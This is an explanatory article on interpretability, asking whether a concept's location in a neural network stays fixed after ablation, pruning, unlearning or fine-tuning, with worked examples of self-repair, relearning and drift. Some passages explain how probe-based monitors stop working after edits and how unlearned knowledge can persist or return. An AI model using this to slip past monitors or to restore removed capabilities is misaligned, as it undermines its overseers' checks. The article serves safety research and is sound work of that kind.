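# Does the location of a concept inside a neural network stay fixed when the network is edited?

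## What it means for a concept to have a location, and how that could change

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Much of it links something the network can do to one part of the network. For example, it may link recalling a fact to a few neurons, or refusing harmful requests to a direction in the activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes a text). That part is the concept's *location*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, defines a concept as a unit of information recognisable as the same across different contexts, such as a dog, the colour red or words of praise.

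Safety methods rely on knowing where a concept is located in a network. Developers delete the part that carries dangerous knowledge, suppress it while the model runs, or attach a monitor that raises an alarm when it becomes active. These methods assume that the part is still the right one after somebody edits the network or trains it further. Whether it is depends on the network and on the meaning of "location", which people use in several senses.

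### Inside a transformer

Take a language model that receives the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and continues it with "Paris". The model is a transformer, the architecture behind most current chat assistants. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this running vector, the *residual stream*, as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back in. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector at a position after L layers is

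h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

where h_0 stands for the token itself, a_k is what the attention heads in layer k add, and m_k is what the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) in layer k adds. At the last position the network compares h_L with one vector per possible next token and so gives each token a score. "Paris" gets the highest. Since the stream is a sum and each score is a dot product, the score of "Paris" splits into one contribution per component, which is why it makes sense to credit particular parts of the network at all.

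Attention heads move information between positions. A head at the word "of" assigns weights to the earlier positions, combines information from them in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the stream at "of". An MLP works on each position separately. Each of its neurons fires when the stream matches the pattern in the neuron's input weights, and then adds its output weights to the stream. In a simplified account, an MLP neuron in an early layer fires at "Tower" when "Eiffel" came before it and adds something that stands for Paris. A later head copies that to "of", where the scoring step uses it. A set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour like this is called a *circuit*.

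The "something that stands for Paris" is usually a *concept direction*, a vector v whose dot product with h is large when the concept is present and that pushes the output towards the concept when added to the stream. Some concepts may not have such a direction. Barez and colleagues call the idea that concepts are directions a useful approximation that holds in some settings. A related hypothesis, superposition, is that networks encode more concepts than the stream has dimensions, so directions overlap and a single neuron responds to several unrelated things.

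Researchers commonly find directions in two ways. One is to train a *probe*, a small and usually linear classifier, on labelled examples (texts about Paris, texts about other cities) to detect the concept in the activations. The other is to train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which learns a large dictionary of directions without labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of these directions, because a training penalty keeps most of the coefficients at zero. Researchers then name each dictionary entry, or *feature*, by looking at which texts activate it.

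A direction has meaning only relative to a coordinate system. Elhage and colleagues note that if you rotate the residual stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in the same way, the network's outputs stay exactly the same. If R is the rotation, the Paris direction v becomes Rv. Each dot product inside the network is unchanged, since (Rv)·(Rh) = v·h, but a probe saved before the rotation now computes v·(Rh), which can be very different from v·h. In theory, this means single coordinates of the stream have no special meaning, but in practice some do, which *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes to the Adam optimiser, a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. A general rotation of the neurons inside an MLP would change the network's output, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron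 individually.

### Three claims behind "the concept is here"

Someone who says that the concept of Paris is located in a certain part of a network may mean that the concept can be read from that part, that the network's output depends on it, or that the weights storing the concept are there. Different experiments support each of these claims.

A probe tests whether a concept can be read from the network. The result depends on the probe as well as on the network. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on what different disciplines mean by "representation", compares this to an encrypted file, which represents its contents only for somebody with the key. Interpretability researchers mostly use linear probes, because a powerful enough probe can construct the concept from unrelated signals. As a further check, they train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that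 of the original probe.

Researchers test dependence by *ablation*, which means replacing a component's output during a run and seeing what happens to the answer. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists the usual replacements, which are zeros, the average output over a dataset, or the output on some other input. The argument for using another input is that zeros and averages put the network in states it would never reach on real text. Causal tracing, a method for finding where a model recalls a fact, instead restores activations from the original input during a run on a corrupted one.

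The measured effect of an ablation also depends on whether later components are allowed to respond. Suppose one head adds 3 points to the score of "Paris", and a later head normally adds nothing but adds 2 points when the first head's output is removed. The first head's *direct effect*, with everything else held fixed, is 3 points, but its *total effect*, which includes the later head's response, is 1 point.

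Neither test shows where the weights store anything. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that, in methods that work on activations, a module can look critical because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier in the network, while the capability sits in other weights. They take two models with the same architecture, one of which shows the capability more strongly, and copy a single component's weights from the stronger model into the weaker one, keeping the input the same. If this restores an internal signature of the capability, those weights are a candidate for where it is stored. The method can only find what differs between the two models.

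A toy network shows how the three claims come apart. It has three parts that matter:

- Neuron N fires at "Eiffel Tower" and writes the Paris direction there.
- Head H copies whatever city it finds on a landmark to the last position, where the scoring step reads it. It would do the same for Rome and the Colosseum.
- Head K also copies the city to the last position, but writes it along a different direction that nothing later reads.

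| Place | Can a probe read "Paris" in its output? | Does ablating it change the answer? | Do its weights store the fact? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron N | yes | yes | yes |
| Head H | yes | yes | no |
| Head K | yes | no | no |

The last column shows the result of a weight swap into a second copy of the network in which N is blank. Copying N's weights into it restores "Paris", while copying H's weights does nothing because the two versions of H are the same. A developer who wants to remove the fact might delete H because the ablation result for H looked convincing. "Paris" would disappear from the answers, as would "Rome", but the association would still be in N, and training a new copying head would recover it.

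Even at a single site, the ideal direction for detecting a concept can also be a poor choice for changing it, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. Suppose texts about Paris differ from texts about other cities, on average, only along the first of two coordinates, so that the difference of the means is Δμ = (1, 0). Suppose also that unrelated variation moves both coordinates up and down together, with variance 1 in each and covariance 0.9. If the activations are normally distributed, the best linear detector is Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of that variation. This is proportional to (1, −0.9), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the shared noise. The detector therefore points 42 degrees away from Δμ, the direction commonly used for steering (adding a direction to the activations to change behaviour). If later training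 removes the shared noise, the best detector rotates 42 degrees to (1, 0), although the difference between the classes has not changed.

### The edits

Ablation overrides an activation during a run but leaves the weights unchanged, so the next run is back to normal. The other edits considered here change the weights. Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole components, often to make a model smaller. A targeted weight edit alters a chosen matrix, for instance so that the model answers "Rome" where it used to answer "Paris". Unlearning changes the weights so that the model no longer produces chosen knowledge. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data, for any purpose, and can change every weight.

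*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), a study of neurons tied to single entities, makes the same distinction between reversible interventions on activations, which test how a model retrieves a fact at run time, and persistent changes to its weights. The distinction matters for explaining how the network behaves afterwards. Zeroing a head's output at every position gives the same results as pruning that head, but only the pruned network might then be trained further. Any ability that appears after an ablation was already in the weights, because ablation involves no learning.

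### Four ways a concept can seem to move

After an edit, researchers may find the concept "Paris" in a part of the network where nobody had found it before, or no longer find it where they used to. At least four different things can make the concept seem to have moved.

*Revealed redundancy* means that an unchanged part of the network can carry the concept once the usual part is gone. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives a minimal example, a component C that is active if A or B is active. Corrupting either A or B alone leaves C active. After someone removes A, the concept seems to have moved to B, but B could already carry it. One sign of this redundancy is that the network still produces the answer immediately after the edit, before any further training. One can confirm it in the original network by checking that removing A and B together destroys the answer, while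 removing either one alone does not. Self-repair, in which later components offset part of the loss from an ablation, is closely related.

*Relearning* means that further training restores a concept the network had lost. Right after the edit, the network doesn't give the answer, and newly fitted probes can't detect the concept at any layer. Both the answer and a readable trace return only with further training. The concept may return to its old site or a different one, and swapping weights between the networks from before and after retraining can help narrow down which. If training on text that never mentions Paris brings back the answer "Paris", the text can't have supplied the fact, so some information about it must have survived the edit.

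In *drift*, training moves the direction, features or components that encode the concept, while the model can keep outputting "Paris" throughout. Barez and colleagues warn that checkpoints of the same model may use different bases, so a feature in one does not automatically correspond to a feature in the next. Drift would show up as a saved probe getting worse while a newly fitted one does as well as before, and as interventions working along the new direction but no longer along the old one. If ablation shows that the same heads and neurons still matter, only the direction has changed. If other heads and neurons now perform their function, the components have changed too.

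When the developer deleted H, the result was *blocked access*, meaning that the concept is still encoded where it was, but the output no longer uses it. The saved probe still works at the old site, even though the network no longer gives the answer. This isn't conclusive, since a probe would also have read "Paris" from head K, which never influenced anything. Better evidence is that restoring the missing link, for instance by pasting in H's output from the original network, brings back the answer without changing the site.

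A sequence of edits can mix these. Unlearning might block access to a stored fact, and later fine-tuning might open a new route to it, which looks just like relearning in the model's behavior. Distinguishing the two requires measurements taken between the steps, so testing the model only at the start and end is not enough.

### What a sound test needs

Researchers need to measure the concept's original location before and after the edit, using both the saved probe and a new one fitted to the edited network. A developer can use the saved probe to check whether an existing monitor would still work, and the new one to check whether the information is still present at that location.

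Researchers then have to search for a new site. They should also search the original network, with the same method and effort, because searching only the edited network will make every backup component they find look new, even though it was there before the edit.

Both sites need a causal check. Barez and colleagues define the necessity of a set of components as 1 minus the ratio of performance with the set ablated to performance without the ablation. If the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the necessity is 0.75. They measure sufficiency by replacing everything outside the set and seeing how much performance remains, and they recommend comparing both numbers with those for random sets of the same size. Removing components one at a time will miss A and B in the OR example. Restoring them one at a time finds both in that example, but fails if C needs both A *and* B. So the check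 should include removal and restoration, and should remove the old and new sites together as well as separately. If the claim is about where the weights store the concept, the check also needs a weight swap.

The last requirement is a baseline for noise. Barez and colleagues note that two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random seeds can learn substantially different dictionaries, so a feature that seems to have vanished after fine-tuning might also be missing from a second SAE trained on the original model. Running the whole procedure twice on the unedited network shows how much the results differ without any edit. For fine-tuning, it also helps to train another copy for the same number of steps on unrelated text, which shows how much movement any training causes. If two probes for Paris, fitted to different samples from the same unedited network, already point 20 degrees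 apart, a turn of 25 degrees after fine-tuning is hardly evidence that the concept moved.

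## How other components make up part of the loss after an ablation

The idea that another part of a network can take over a function when its usual part is removed comes from ablation experiments on language models between 2022 and 2024. In these experiments, removing a component often reduced performance much less than the component's normal contribution would suggest, because later parts of the network partly compensated for the loss, an effect called self-repair.

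### Name movers and their backups

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the first case by accident in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They were looking for the circuit that GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is the indirect object, "Mary". They measured the score (or logit) of the correct name minus the score of the other name. Over 100,000 such sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

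The circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and three *name movers* (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, counteract the name movers by lowering the score of whatever name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the identity of the name but keeps the grammar. The margin fell by only 5%, because other heads were now writing "Mary" to the output. The researchers called the eight strongest of these *backup name movers*, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. These heads had contributed little in the intact network. Four behave much like name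 movers, two copy both names about equally, and two mostly attend to "John".

Some of the recovery also came from two heads that normally lower the score of "Mary". After the name movers were ablated, head 10.7 raised that score slightly, and head 11.10 lowered it less than before. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains why. Given the text "All's fair in love and", early parts of GPT-2 Small predict "love" again because it has just occurred. Head 10.7 detects that prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which helps the model predict "war" instead. This mechanism, called *copy suppression*, accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on general text. In the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already occurred, so head 10.7 suppresses it. Ablating the name movers weakens that prediction, so the head has less to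 suppress. Together, the two heads account for 39% of the repair that McDougall and colleagues measured in heads after the name movers.

The backup heads respond differently, attending less to a name while the name movers are copying it and more once the copying stops. It is less clear what they respond to. When McDougall and colleagues removed the direction for the word "Mary" from the name movers' signal, most backup heads hardly changed, so they must respond mainly to other directions in that signal. Researchers also disagree about what the backups do in the intact network. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as dormant, while *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the components that compensate were opposing the name movers all along.

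### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a larger model on a different task. They tested a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla on 1,209 prompts to be completed with a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they took the model's most likely next token and measured in two ways how each attention layer and MLP layer affected that token's score.

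The direct effect was the dot product of the layer's own output with the token's output vector, with the final normalisation kept at its usual value. The total effect was measured by resample ablation, which replaces the layer's output with its output on another prompt and lets all later layers recompute. Single replacements gave noisy results, so the total effect was averaged over 15 of them.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also break later layers that rely on it. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues compared the direct effect of each later layer before and after the ablation. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more than usual, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the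 *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads when somebody cuts one off. Many late MLP layers normally lower the leading token's score, and they lowered it less when the ablated attention layer no longer raised it.

Adding up these changes gives the compensation for an ablation:

compensation = sum over later layers of (direct effect in the ablated run − direct effect in the normal run)

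In the middle of the network, the compensation grew roughly in proportion to the direct effect that the ablation had removed. This relationship was most predictable at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance across prompts. When a middle layer was ablated, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score, so ablating an attention layer that adds 1 point would lower the score by about 0.3. Early layers didn't fit the pattern, because they have large total effects and almost no direct effect. The last layers have few layers after them that could compensate.

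The 92% figure is weaker evidence for backups than it appears. At layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLP layers suppressing the token less, and very little came from attention layers replacing the ablated component's contribution. Attention layers contributed considerably more when earlier layers were ablated.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated one attention head at a time on text from The Pile, a large public training dataset, using up to a million tokens per model. They tested models from several families, including GPT-2, Llama and Pythia (a set of open research models in different sizes). Their definition is

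self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's score and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Replacing its output with the output on unrelated text brings the direct effect to about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, and found self-repair, usually partial, for many heads in the later layers of all these models. The amount varied widely between tokens for the same head. Sometimes almost nothing made up for the loss, and sometimes the correct token scored higher without the head than with it. For one head in the 410-million-parameter Pythia, they saw no clear relation between its direct effect and the change in score. Because of this variation, a researcher can't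 assume that 70% of every loss is repaired and conclude from a measured drop of 0.3 that the component contributed 1.

### Repair by normalisation

Part of the repair involves no later head or neuron. Before a transformer scores the possible next tokens, *LayerNorm* divides the final residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Many analyses treat S as a constant, but Rushing and Nanda showed that changes in S contribute to the repair.

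Let r be the final residual stream and L the output vector of the correct token, so that logit = (r·L)/S. Now ablate a head that has no components after it, and call the change in its output ΔH. The stream becomes r + ΔH, and its scale becomes S′. The new score is

logit′ = (r + ΔH)·L / S′ = (S/S′)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

because ΔDE, measured at the original scale, is (ΔH·L)/S. Subtracting the old score gives

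Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

and subtracting ΔDE as well leaves the repair:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1)·(logit + ΔDE)

Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation shortens the stream so that S/S′ = 1.02. Then Δlogit = 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the self-repair is 0.19, although no other component's output has changed.

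The stream tends to get shorter because several components often promote the same token, so the head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in the last layer of the smallest Pythia model they used, and S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most. When they replaced the head's output with zeros instead of a resampled output, the ratio was above 1 on all of those tokens, which is one reason for avoiding zeros.

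The rescaling multiplies every token's score, so how much it helps the correct token depends on its rivals' scores. Suppose a rival token has a score of 8, which the head doesn't affect, and the correct token led by 2 points before the ablation. After the ablation, the correct token would lead by 1.5 points without rescaling and by 1.53 with it. Normalisation therefore restores 0.19 points of the correct token's score but only 0.03 points of its lead.

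Rushing and Nanda estimate that when a head is ablated, LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of the head's direct effect on average, across many layers. For this estimate, they used only the tokens with the largest direct effects and clipped each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, because some raw ratios were extreme. They treat the result as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

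### Erasure neurons, and how the parts add up

McGrath and colleagues had measured suppression by whole MLP layers in Chinchilla. Rushing and Nanda looked for it in individual neurons in GPT-2, Llama and Pythia models. Suppose an early component adds x to a score, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x, although the component's direct effect was x. The 0.7x difference counts as self-repair.

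They found such *erasure neurons* in the last MLP layer of several models, and a few of them often did much of the repair. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama, the single most helpful of the layer's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The most helpful neuron varied from case to case. For a head in the smallest Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. Many other neurons also shifted slightly, some helping and some hurting, so erasure neurons are only part of what happens in these layers.

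*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) combines the mechanisms in one equation, again using the indirect-object task. The fall in the margin equals the direct contribution removed minus three sources of repair: the released copy suppression, the net response of all other heads and MLP layers, and the effect of normalisation. Ablating the ten strongest name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, led to 0.97 points of repair. Released suppression supplied 0.32 of these and the other components 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

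Gupta and colleagues also removed 0.5 points of direct contribution from each of six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. The 410-million-parameter model made up the whole loss and ended slightly above its normal margin, while the 12-billion-parameter model's margin fell by 0.38 points. One reason is that the larger model has much less copy suppression to release, about 0.2 points compared with 1.1 in the smaller one. The larger model does still have backup heads that make up part of the loss. In a second experiment, removing 0.85 points from it lowered the margin by 0.58 points. The margin fell by 0.88 when the researchers held the backup heads at their normal output so that they couldn't respond.

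These figures don't transfer easily between models or tasks. In the same experiment, the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters made up for about a third of the loss, compared with roughly 70% in the middle layers of the similarly sized Chinchilla. But the Pythia study ablated selected heads and measured the margin between two names, while the Chinchilla study ablated whole layers and measured the score of one token. The trend with size comes from a single templated task and may not continue up to today's leading models.

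### Proposed reasons for self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that *dropout* caused this compensation. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network at each training step, which favors networks with spare components. But Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout, also showed the Hydra effect. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for the effect, though it may have contributed to it in GPT-2.

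McGrath and colleagues found the effect puzzling because it protects against a kind of damage that never happens when people use the model. They conjecture, but didn't test, that training sometimes breaks components temporarily, which would reward robustness in the same way dropout does.

Self-repair could also be a by-product of mechanisms that serve other purposes. Normalisation, for example, contributes to repair as a consequence of its arithmetic. Copy suppression is useful in ordinary text because it keeps the model from being too confident that a word will recur. McDougall and colleagues suggest this benefit as one possible reason why suppressing heads form. If they are right, a network could show a lot of self-repair without training ever having favoured it.

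Rushing and Nanda discuss a broader explanation, the *iterative inference* hypothesis. On this view, many layers can do the same job, and each improves the estimate of the answer in the residual stream. The first head to do a task also adds a signal to the stream that marks the task as done. Ablating that head removes the signal, so a later head does the task instead.

Rushing and Nanda have some support for this from the indirect-object task. The backup heads copy names in other kinds of text even without an ablation. They also start copying names if they receive the same residual stream that the name movers read. But Rushing and Nanda also report, anecdotally, that *induction heads*, which continue repeated sequences, don't seem to get repaired.

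*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, even when nothing has been ablated. The pattern develops during pretraining. When the researchers removed the previous layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer often wrote something in the same direction as the missing contribution. This looks like self-repair, though the researchers caution that a different mechanism might cause it. The pattern can't explain the original backup heads, which were found in GPT-2, one of the two families that lack it.

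### Why this is redundancy and not relocation

Ablating the name movers did not change the backup heads' weights, so both sets of heads had the ability to copy names from the start. The ablation revealed this redundancy rather than moving name-copying from the name movers to the backups.

On their own set of prompts, Gong and colleagues found that ablating the three name movers lowered the margin by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, as one would expect if each group can compensate for the loss of the other.

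The name "Mary" also stayed where it was. The name movers and the backups both copy it from an earlier position in the sentence, and ablating the name movers leaves that position unchanged. The ablation changed which heads copy the name from there to the output.

Only part of self-repair is redundancy, even in this sense. The answer's score can recover even though no second component has taken over, because a suppressing head or an erasure neuron subtracts less or because normalisation scales up the remaining scores. A score that stays high after an ablation is therefore not enough to infer that the network has another copy of the concept. To show that, a researcher needs to find the component that now contributes more and check that the score falls when they hold that component at its pre-ablation output.

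### What a small ablation effect leaves open

A component can have a small total effect for different reasons. It may do nothing. It may write something that a later component always cancels, so the output doesn't depend on it. Or it may do important work that a backup takes over when it is ablated. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the last two possibilities with a toy network whose output is the sum of a component and a later response. In both versions, the component has a large direct effect, but ablating it doesn't change the output. Measuring the direct effect as well would distinguish a component that does nothing from the other two, at least if the component writes directly to the output. Telling cancellation from backup requires comparing what the later components do before and after the ablation.

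*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the problem to a theory of causation that interpretability researchers tend to take for granted, in which C causes E if E would not have happened without C. This theory misses causes that are each sufficient on their own, like A and B in the earlier OR example. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. Ablating a single backup in the intact network likewise changes little, so the backups are easy to miss too.

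Rushing and Nanda think this repair does limited damage to circuit research. Someone mapping a circuit mostly needs to know whether a component belongs in it, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they usually stand out even when others make up much of the loss from ablating them. Borderline components can still be misclassified, and on narrow tasks the repair can be close to complete, as it was for the name movers.

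Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter test, *completeness*. If a circuit contains everything the model uses for a task, removing any set of heads from the circuit should leave about the same margin as removing that set from the whole model. A circuit that lacks a backup fails because only the whole model keeps working after the removal. There are too many sets to try them all. Their 26-head circuit, which includes the backups, passed when they chose sets at random or removed one type of head at a time. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets for which the two margins differed by up to 3.09 points, or 87% of the original margin.

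## What returns, and where, when a removed concept is trained again

When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, the weights stayed the same, so the heads that took over must have had the ability already. Further training changes the weights, which makes this conclusion harder to draw. Suppose researchers delete the neurons that respond to place names, train the model again, and find that it recognises place names as well as before. The ability may have survived in another part of the network, or the new training data may have taught it from scratch. For a developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge, relearning from scratch is less worrying, because anyone with data that teaches the knowledge could use it to train any model.

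### Pruning the neurons for place names

The idea that a pruned concept moves elsewhere during retraining comes largely from Lo, Cohen and Barez's *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024). They first fine-tuned three small language models on named entity recognition, the task of marking which words in a news text name a person, place, organisation or something else. The models were DistilBERT and DistilGPT2, which are six-layer compressed versions of BERT and GPT-2, and a 12-layer GPT-2.

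To find the neurons for place names, they took sentences in which each word carries a concept label and compared each neuron's average activation on two groups of words:

r = |mean activation on place names − mean activation on other words|

A neuron that averages 0.9 on place names and 0.2 on other words has an r of 0.7, as does a neuron with the averages reversed. The paper sorts all neurons by r and cuts the list into groups of 100. A neuron's *concept saliency* is the position of its group in the list, scaled so that the top 100 neurons get 1. Judging by how the paper numbers them, these "neurons" are entries of the vector that each layer passes on (the residual stream), not MLP neurons.

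Lo and colleagues then set the weights of the top half of the list to zero and retrained the model on the same task for up to eight epochs (passes through the training data). They scored it by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that accounts for both missed names and false alarms.

| Model and pruned neurons | Before pruning | After pruning | 2 epochs | 8 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
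| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly everything after pruning and regained most of it after two epochs of retraining. To locate the concept, Lo and colleagues ranked the neurons again and counted those with a saliency above 0.5. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of these neurons, at 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, and layer 4 had the largest, at 20%. They concluded that the concept had moved to earlier layers.

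Their second measure, *concept similarity*, compares what a neuron responds to before pruning and after retraining. For each neuron, they took the five words that activate it most at each stage, averaged each set's word vectors (words with related meanings have similar vectors), and computed the cosine between the two averages. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT at first responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words were "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Egyptian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". Neurons with high saliency for place names after retraining tended to have a similarity above 0.5. Lo and colleagues suggest that the related content these neurons held earlier had primed them to take on the concept.

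### Did the place names move?

The pruning removed much more than place names. In one DistilBERT run, F1 fell to 0.049 for place names and to 0.028 for all types of names together. When Lo and colleagues instead pruned the top half of the neurons for *person* names, overall F1 fell to a similar 0.037. Zeroing half of the network broke name recognition in general, so we can learn little about one concept from the network's recovery.

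In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did far more damage than removing the supposed place-name neurons, so the ranking didn't pick out the neurons that the task depends on most. Lo and colleagues argue that fast recovery is specific to concept neurons because recovery was slower after random pruning. But the randomly pruned model had more performance to recover, and it gained more in the first two epochs (0.111 against 0.069).

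The evidence for a move to earlier layers also has problems. Saliency is a rank, so some neurons rank highest even in a network with no information about places. Lo and colleagues also removed exactly the neurons that had a saliency above 0.5 before pruning. In DistilBERT, the last layer lost the most neurons, and the second count covers only the survivors, so that layer's share would probably have fallen even if nothing had moved. Average saliency, which doesn't depend on how many neurons a layer has left, was still highest in the last layer after retraining in the person-name experiment (0.87, compared with 0.80 in each of the two layers before it).

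The DistilGPT2 results seem to contain a mistake. Lo and colleagues report each layer's share of the salient neurons in two tables, one for random pruning and one for concept pruning. Both start from the same base model, but its last layer has 7.0% of the salient neurons in the random-pruning table and 25.8% in the concept-pruning table. The "pruned and retrained" column for concept pruning matches the base model in the random-pruning table to within one percentage point in every layer, so the base and retrained columns for concept pruning are probably swapped. If so, the last layer's share rose from about 8% to 26%, which is the opposite of a move to earlier layers. The last layer's share also rose in GPT-2, from 0.8% to 11.2%. In both models, the last layer had lost few neurons to pruning and so had more left to count, which could explain much of the increase.

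The evidence for priming is mixed. In DistilGPT2, most neurons had a similarity above 0.5 whether or not they had become salient for place names. In the person-name experiment with DistilBERT, the last layer had the highest saliency but an average similarity of only 0.04. Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link.

Even if the measurements were perfect, the results would fit ordinary learning from the retraining data as well as they fit relocation. The English part of the dataset has about 15,000 training sentences with over 7,000 labelled place names, and the pruned model saw all of them in every epoch. Lo and colleagues don't report whether a new probe could still find place names in the surviving neurons before retraining, or whether ablating the newly salient neurons afterwards would remove the ability again. They did show that a badly damaged network can quickly regain a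 skill when trained on it.

### Comparing with a model that never had the knowledge

A control can separate these two explanations. Researchers train a second model in the same way as the first, but without the data that teaches the concept. They then give this comparison model and the edited model the same further training:

head start = gain of the edited model − gain of the comparison model

Suppose both models answer 5% of the questions correctly at first, and after the same training the edited model answers 60% and the comparison model 20%. The comparison model gained 15 percentage points from the training data alone, so the other 40 points of the edited model's 55-point gain must come from something that survived the edit. If both models instead reach 20%, there is no sign that anything survived.

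This comparison model is also the usual ideal for unlearning. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, defines the task as approximating a model retrained without the unwanted data. Retraining a large model costs too much, so many researchers instead fine-tune one copy of a model on invented facts and leave those facts out of another copy's training.

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) used eight methods to make a one-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn questions from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. They then trained the unlearned models on those questions for one epoch. The models recovered the answers far faster than the comparison model learned them for the first time, so a large part of the recovery was not new learning.

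The result can differ between datasets. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with retrained ones. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model recovered less of the forgotten class than the retrained model did, while on celebrity faces every unlearned model recovered more. Although each figure comes from a single run, the contrast is a good reason not to treat recovery as evidence that the concept survived unless there is a control.

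Leaving the answers out of the further training data is an easier safeguard, but it isn't always enough. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studied models that store facts as links between entities. Even the retrained model, which had never been trained on the forgotten facts, recovered some of them after an update that also left them out, presumably because the remaining facts helped to predict the missing ones.

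A head start in relearning doesn't show that the concept is still there. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them to another, to imitate children adopted abroad. After a switch from German to French, accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about the same as when the model got shuffled audio (25.4%). When trained on their first language again, such models learned it 14% faster than models without that early exposure, and also faster than models whose first language had been a related one.

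Plantinga and colleagues traced the advantage to the first four of the encoder's twelve layers, which process sounds before the model distinguishes phonemes. When they swapped in the earliest layers of a model that had never been exposed to the lost language, a significant part of the advantage disappeared. The higher layers kept almost no trace of the language. So the models had kept some useful low-level features and had to relearn the rest, rather than regain access to knowledge that had been blocked. To tell these two cases apart, researchers have to look inside the edited model before they train it again.

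### Recovery after unlearning

Some unlearning methods use *gradient ascent*, which runs ordinary training in reverse so that the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text. Others train the model to say "I don't know" or push its activations towards random values. Ren and colleagues distinguish methods meant to remove knowledge from those meant only to suppress it, and note growing evidence that many of the first kind also only suppress it.

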